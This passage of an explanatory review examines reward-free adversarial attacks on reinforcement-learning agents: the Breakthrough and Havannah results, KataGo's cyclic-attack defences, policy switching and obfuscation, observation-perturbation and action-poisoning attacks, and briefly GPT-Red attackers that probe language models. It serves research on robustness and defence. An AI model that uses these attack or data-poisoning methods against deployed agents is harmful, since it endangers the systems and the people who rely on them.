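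Something like this could have happened in Breakthrough. The ordinary learner lost in about 21 moves, so the attacker probably defended better in the recordings where it lasted longer. The −1 for unfamiliar positions works a little like pessimism, and entropy rewards the attacker for keeping the game going. Breakthrough has no draws, so an attacker that keeps the victim from winning must eventually win.

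There are reasons to doubt that the data explain most of the result. The exploration phase aims for varied data, and Li and colleagues found that the true reward matters more when data are varied. They also found that when all recordings had the same length, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour they learned from. If the data explained most of the result, random rewards should also have worked well in Breakthrough, but they gave only 10%. However, those agents had a different discount factor, and the paper doesn't say whether they received the −1 penalty.

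Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) reported a similar finding in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. While testing methods for learning rewards from human preferences, they found that on many standard datasets they could replace every reward with zero or a constant and do as well or better. An earlier paper on the same problem, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), tested several methods, including batch-constrained Q-learning, which Fujimoto and colleagues name as an example of a suitable planner. The 2021 paper attributes the effect to the similarity between batch methods and plain imitation, which needs no rewards if the data come from experts. In a maze where the agent had to travel to random goals, removing the rewards made performance much worse. Under 1% of the games in the Breakthrough data were wins, which is nothing like expert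 play, so imitation can't explain the attacker's success.

Wrong rewards have since become a way to check datasets. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses zero, random and negated rewards to identify data on which the reward makes too little difference. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a zero-reward score beside the true-reward score for every task. The same check would help a lot in Breakthrough, where training an attacker on a constant reward, with the same discount factor and −1 penalty, would show whether the victim's entropy contributed anything.

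How well agents tolerate bad reward labels varies by method and task. In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), a system for managing blood sugar deteriorated significantly only when all of its labels were wrong. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) found that labels of zero disrupted two methods that build estimates on other estimates, as Q-learning does, more than a third method.

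Language models have produced a similar puzzle, though not in batch learning. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training one maths model on random rewards raised its score on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about why. One possible explanation is that the maths model had already seen many of the test problems. In experiments described in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), random rewards made reasoning worse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random rewards can reinforce useful behaviour the model can already produce. The Breakthrough attacker's planning network started from random weights, so it had no such behaviour to reinforce. Anything it learned had to come from the recording, the reward or the training procedure.

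Nobody seems to have published a replication of the Breakthrough result, and the paper doesn't link to code for its attackers.

### The limitations the authors state

Fujimoto and colleagues list three limitations. Their environments are much simpler than realistic ones, such as a driving simulation with pedestrians. They assume perfect information, and they suggest that future work test cases where the attacker or the victim can't see the whole state. They also lack a theory of entropy, and they recommend studying the cases where their intuition fails.

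## Defences and safe deployment

Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that keeping an agent's reward secret does not protect it if an attacker can watch what it does. They suggest that researchers should study attackers without access to the reward, as a more realistic model than attackers that share the environment's rewards with the victim. In the abstract on the conference's site, they add that developers need to understand policy obfuscation (making an agent's policy hard to infer from its visible actions) better before they deploy reinforcement learning in the real world.

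In Breakthrough, an attacker with no access to the game's rewards beat a trained victim almost every time. This one case is enough to show that keeping rewards secret doesn't guarantee safety. It doesn't show that secrecy is useless, since in Havannah, training the attacker on the victim's entropy worked no better than training it on random rewards.

The threat to cars and drones is an extrapolation. The attacker's table of action counts is useful only if the victim keeps returning to the same states. States recur at least sometimes on a game board, but hardly ever on a road, where positions and speeds vary continuously. An attacker on a road would also see only part of the situation and would need thousands of practice runs against a victim whose operator did not intervene. It could practise on a copy, such as a drone of the same model, but anyone who owns a copy can probably work out a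 good deal about its objective.

The premise that rewards are hard to access seems sound. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* that a deployed agent runs only its policy. Its rewards and value function are needed in training, so an outsider has no obvious way to read them.

Fujimoto and colleagues propose three defences that they did not evaluate: testing agents against reward-free attackers, never keeping an agent static, and switching between several policies.

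### Attackers as test opponents

Before deploying an agent for an important task, developers could train a reward-free attacker against it. If the attacker succeeds, an outsider might too, and the developers can fix the weakness first.

The Breakthrough results show that passing such a test would be weak evidence of an agent's robustness. A developer who tested the victim only against the attacker that could read its policy would have missed the weakness that the move-counting attacker found.

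Developers know the reward, so it is also unclear why they should test with an attacker that doesn't. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) give their attacker extensive access to the system, partly because such attacks can expose weaknesses that weaker tests miss. A reward-free attacker is more useful for estimating what an outsider could do, and it might reveal harms that the reward leaves out.

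The best evidence on repairing such weaknesses comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but an earlier adversary beat it in 97% of games. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then captures the ring because KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. Amateurs beat this adversary easily. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences against such "cyclic" attacks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Their attackers trained to win and could query KataGo's network, so the results are evidence about the defences but not about victim entropy.

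KataGo's developers retrained it by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that show the attack. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, with 8% of the computation used for the defence, it won 92% of games. Another adversary won 91% with a new attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

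KataGo then went through nine rounds of attack and repair. The final version lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained on, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo, beat it 81% of the time. The repairs did help when KataGo searched eight times as much per move, and it then lost only 4% of games to that adversary. The attacker from the last round, however, won 42% of games even when KataGo searched 128 times as much.

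Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a known attack takes little computation, but none of their defences worked against attackers that adapted. Developers who follow Fujimoto's advice would therefore have to train new attackers after every repair. This would take a lot of computation, since finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation and searches for situations in which an agent fails, without training an opponent.

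Retraining an agent to resist attacks can also make it perform worse when no attacker is present. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, retrained a team of StarCraft agents against a fixed group of attackers. The team's win rate under attack rose from 0% to 80%, but its win rate without attackers fell from 95% to 35%. (The paper's text and table name different maps for this test.) A more sophisticated defence kept a victim's win rate at 82% under attack, but this fell to 38% after the number of attackers changed and they retrained.

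Test attackers can also be too specialised. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes attackers trained to find weaknesses in language models. When only the attacker learned, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained against.

### Agents that keep learning

The advice never to keep an agent static is meant to make the attacker's data outdated. If the victim has changed since the attacker recorded its games, the recordings no longer match how it plays.

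The nine rounds in Go resemble a slow version of this defence. Each updated victim beat the attackers trained against its predecessors, but it stayed fixed while the next attacker trained, and usually lost to that attacker. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim while attackers are still learning, but they didn't test this.

An agent that keeps learning also has to retain its defences against old attacks. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) distinguishes an "arms race", where each new wind-farm controller trains only against the latest adversary, from training against all earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues attribute the Go victims' continued success against old attackers to their training data, which still included games from every previous round.

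More seriously, an agent that learns from experience can learn from an attacker. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers agents that are still learning and an attacker that can change both their actions and the rewards they receive. Changing only the actions or only the rewards has limits, but changing both is efficient and successful.

An attacker may not need to see rewards to poison an agent's training data. In *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) altered actions in recorded training data without using rewards, although they did use a small set of expert examples. In one simulated walking task, an agent trained on the altered data scored 25.7, down from 109.9. The benefit of their method for choosing which actions to alter varied by task. Altering randomly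 chosen actions lowered the walking score only to 62.4, but in another task it lowered the score from 86.7 to 24.8, close to the 23.2 their method achieved.

Continued learning also means that operators can't validate an agent just once. They would have to validate it again after every update or accept unchecked behaviour. The second option would be risky because retraining can damage normal performance, as it did for the StarCraft team that lost most of its normal ability.

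### Switching between policies

Fujimoto and colleagues also suggest training several policies with different algorithms and switching between them "when appropriate". An attacker that has practised against one policy would then face a different one. Developers would have to train and validate every policy, and the agent would sometimes use one that isn't its best.

Fujimoto and his co-authors don't say when switching policies is appropriate. An agent that switches only under attack needs a way to detect attacks. Picking a policy at random before each game removes that need, but an attacker can train against the mixture just as it would against a single policy.

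A mixture could still mislead an attacker that relies on entropy. Suppose that in some state two policies each always make the same move, but their moves differ, so each policy has zero entropy there. An attacker that counts moves over many games, half of them against each policy, sees a 50–50 split and records an entropy of 0.69. It will learn to seek out states where the policies disagree, even if neither policy is weak there. An attacker that learns from wins and losses wouldn't make this mistake.

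Having several policies helps little if they share a weakness. For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's. An adapted adversary beat it in 78% of games. Even the original adversary, which loses to amateurs and had never played the new program, won 2.5%. Cyclic attacks also work against several other superhuman Go programs. The researchers think the likely common cause is training by self-play, and they consider methods that train a whole population of strategies promising.

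Lim and Soh (2022) found similar evidence outside Go. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they showed that attacks by other agents in a shared environment transfer from one victim to another. Using different algorithms, as Fujimoto suggests, might help, but only if the difference affects whatever causes the weakness. Attacking defenders that really do differ is harder because one trick won't work on all of them, but an attacker can still succeed. The attackers in *GPT-Red*, which trained against many defenders with different strengths, learned to probe each defender for its own weaknesses.

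### Hiding the policy

Fujimoto and colleagues don't explain how an agent might obfuscate its policy. The simplest way would be to add random actions, but by their own argument that would help the attacker, who is trying to raise the agent's entropy. An agent that picks one of four actions at random a fifth of the time, and otherwise takes its preferred action, has a Shannon entropy of 0.59 nats, out of a maximum of 1.39. The preferred action would still be the most frequent by far, so an attacker could identify it after a few more observations.

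Choosing at random only among equally good actions would not reduce the agent's reward. But it would not protect the agent in states with a single good action, which matter most in the paper's argument.

People would also find an unpredictable agent harder to work with. Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, assume that a group is cooperating once its behaviour becomes predictable in at least some states. A self-driving car could signal its next move to people nearby and keep the rest of its policy hidden, but a nearby attacker would see the signal too.

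Zhu and colleagues describe the same tension in teams of agents that must stay within safety limits. These agents rely on each other to respect the limits, which Zhu and colleagues believe makes them more predictable and so easier to target. Their attack altered what some of the agents observed, causing many more safety violations while the team's reward held steady. This doesn't prove that predictability made the agents vulnerable, and the attacker knew far more than Fujimoto's.

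### What later attackers know

Later researchers have often kept the premise that the attacker can't see the victim's rewards, but have found other signals for it to learn from. Zheng and colleagues trained an attacker that is told only whether the victim succeeded. In a game between a runner and a blocker that Gleave and colleagues had used, it won 83.91% of the time, more often than Gleave's method did in the same tests. In a two-player game, though, being told whether the victim succeeded is the same as being told who won, so this attacker had no less information than Gleave's. It did better because a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations or trying new behaviour helped it explore better.

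Peng and colleagues' work comes closest to the car example. Their attackers are bystanders that take no part in the victim's task and see only part of the environment. They learn the outcome after each episode, and their training uses two signs of failure, damage to the victim and delay to its task. The second is much the same as Fujimoto's game length. In a driving simulation with three attacking cars, the victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12% on a highway and from 72% to 28% at an intersection. However, training took two million episodes in one StarCraft scenario, and nobody could run that many unnoticed on a real road.

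*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) describes two attackers that hiding agents' actions wouldn't stop. One sees what the agents in a team observe, but not their actions or rewards, and the other sees nothing. Both can slightly alter the agents' observations, which Fujimoto's attacker cannot do. Across 22 cooperative tasks, such attacks could be effective. In several tasks, the attacker that saw observations did as well as or better than attackers that had learned to imitate the victims' policies.

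| Attack | What the attacker knows | What it controls | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | The current state and whether the victim succeeded | An opponent, or small changes to the victim's input | 83.91% success in the runner-and-blocker game |
| Peng and colleagues | Part of the state, and the outcome of each episode | Bystanders in the same environment | Highway success fell from 100% to 12% |
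| Andam and colleagues | The agents' observations, or nothing | Small changes to those observations | Effective attacks possible without actions or rewards |
| He and colleagues | Recorded states and actions, and some expert examples | The training data | Score in one walking task fell from 109.9 to 25.7 |

None of these studies tests Fujimoto's method. The Peng, He and Tseng papers don't cite his paper, and Andam and colleagues leave it out of their table of earlier attacks. The Fujimoto in He's references is Scott Fujimoto, who works on batch reinforcement learning. These studies support the idea that an attacker can do without the victim's rewards, but they provide no evidence that victim entropy is a good substitute.

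### Fujimoto's work on cooperation

In *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, Fujimoto and Arthur Paul Pedersen of the City University of New York argue that methods that help agents learn to cooperate faster also give attackers a new target. The paper is marked as a preliminary draft, not to be cited without permission.

One such method gives each agent the average observation of a large group, because tracking every member would be impractical. An attacker could then make small, coordinated changes to many members, which wouldn't cancel out in the average as random errors mostly would. The draft suggests that they can add up, though the average can never move further than the largest single change. Another target is the measure that determines whether an agent cooperates or defects.

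Their one experiment concerns shared beliefs. In a trading game, two players each receive one of 12 items, send each other one message, and then privately request a trade. Both earn a reward of 1 if each asks to swap its own item for the one the other holds, and nothing otherwise. The players learn using a public belief, an estimate of what each player holds based on everything both have seen.

Fujimoto and Pedersen disturbed these beliefs during training. After 1,000 episodes, undisturbed groups had almost always reached the best policy. Disturbed groups reached it much less often and on average did not converge to it.

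This attack is very different from a reward-free one because the attacker can read the victims' network parameters and interferes with their training. The disturbances are also large, at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on beliefs that lie between 0 and 1. Without a comparison with random noise of the same size, it's hard to tell whether the groups failed because of a specific weakness or because their beliefs had become mostly wrong.

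The draft also uses "obfuscation" to mean a harmful kind of social behaviour. In its example, a mediator quietly stirs up disagreement because it sells something that gains value while negotiations are stalled.

In *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, a short position paper without experiments, Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) consider agents that must work with teammates they have never met. For example, power plants might need to coordinate with unfamiliar agents from allied plants, and automated vehicles have to deal with human road users. They argue that developers must train and evaluate such agents with adversaries present, because an attacker might secretly control a teammate. An agent may also need to respond differently to an adversary than to a partner who is merely bad at the task. They cite the reward-free attacks paper as one example of work on attacks that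 could cause similar harm in this setting.

Later work shows that the results of such tests depend heavily on the choice of adversary. In a cooperative game, an adversary can ruin the result by refusing to play, which doesn't show whether the other agents are robust. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that every victim in a coin-collecting game scored zero against an ordinary adversary, because the adversary collected no coins. Adversaries that had to play rationally did find real weaknesses, and training with them produced more robust agents. Fujimoto's navigation experiment also fails to distinguish robust agents from fragile ones if its attacker wandered off.

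Fujimoto later turned to evaluation more generally. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) propose ways to measure how well agents cope with observations unlike those they trained on. They warn that plots showing successful training can hide overfitting or dependence on the experimental set-up. The Breakthrough victim is a good example, because it was strong against random players but nearly helpless against one attacker. PNNL lists AI's impact on US critical infrastructure among Fujimoto's current interests, but he doesn't seem to have said anything further in public about reward-free attacks.
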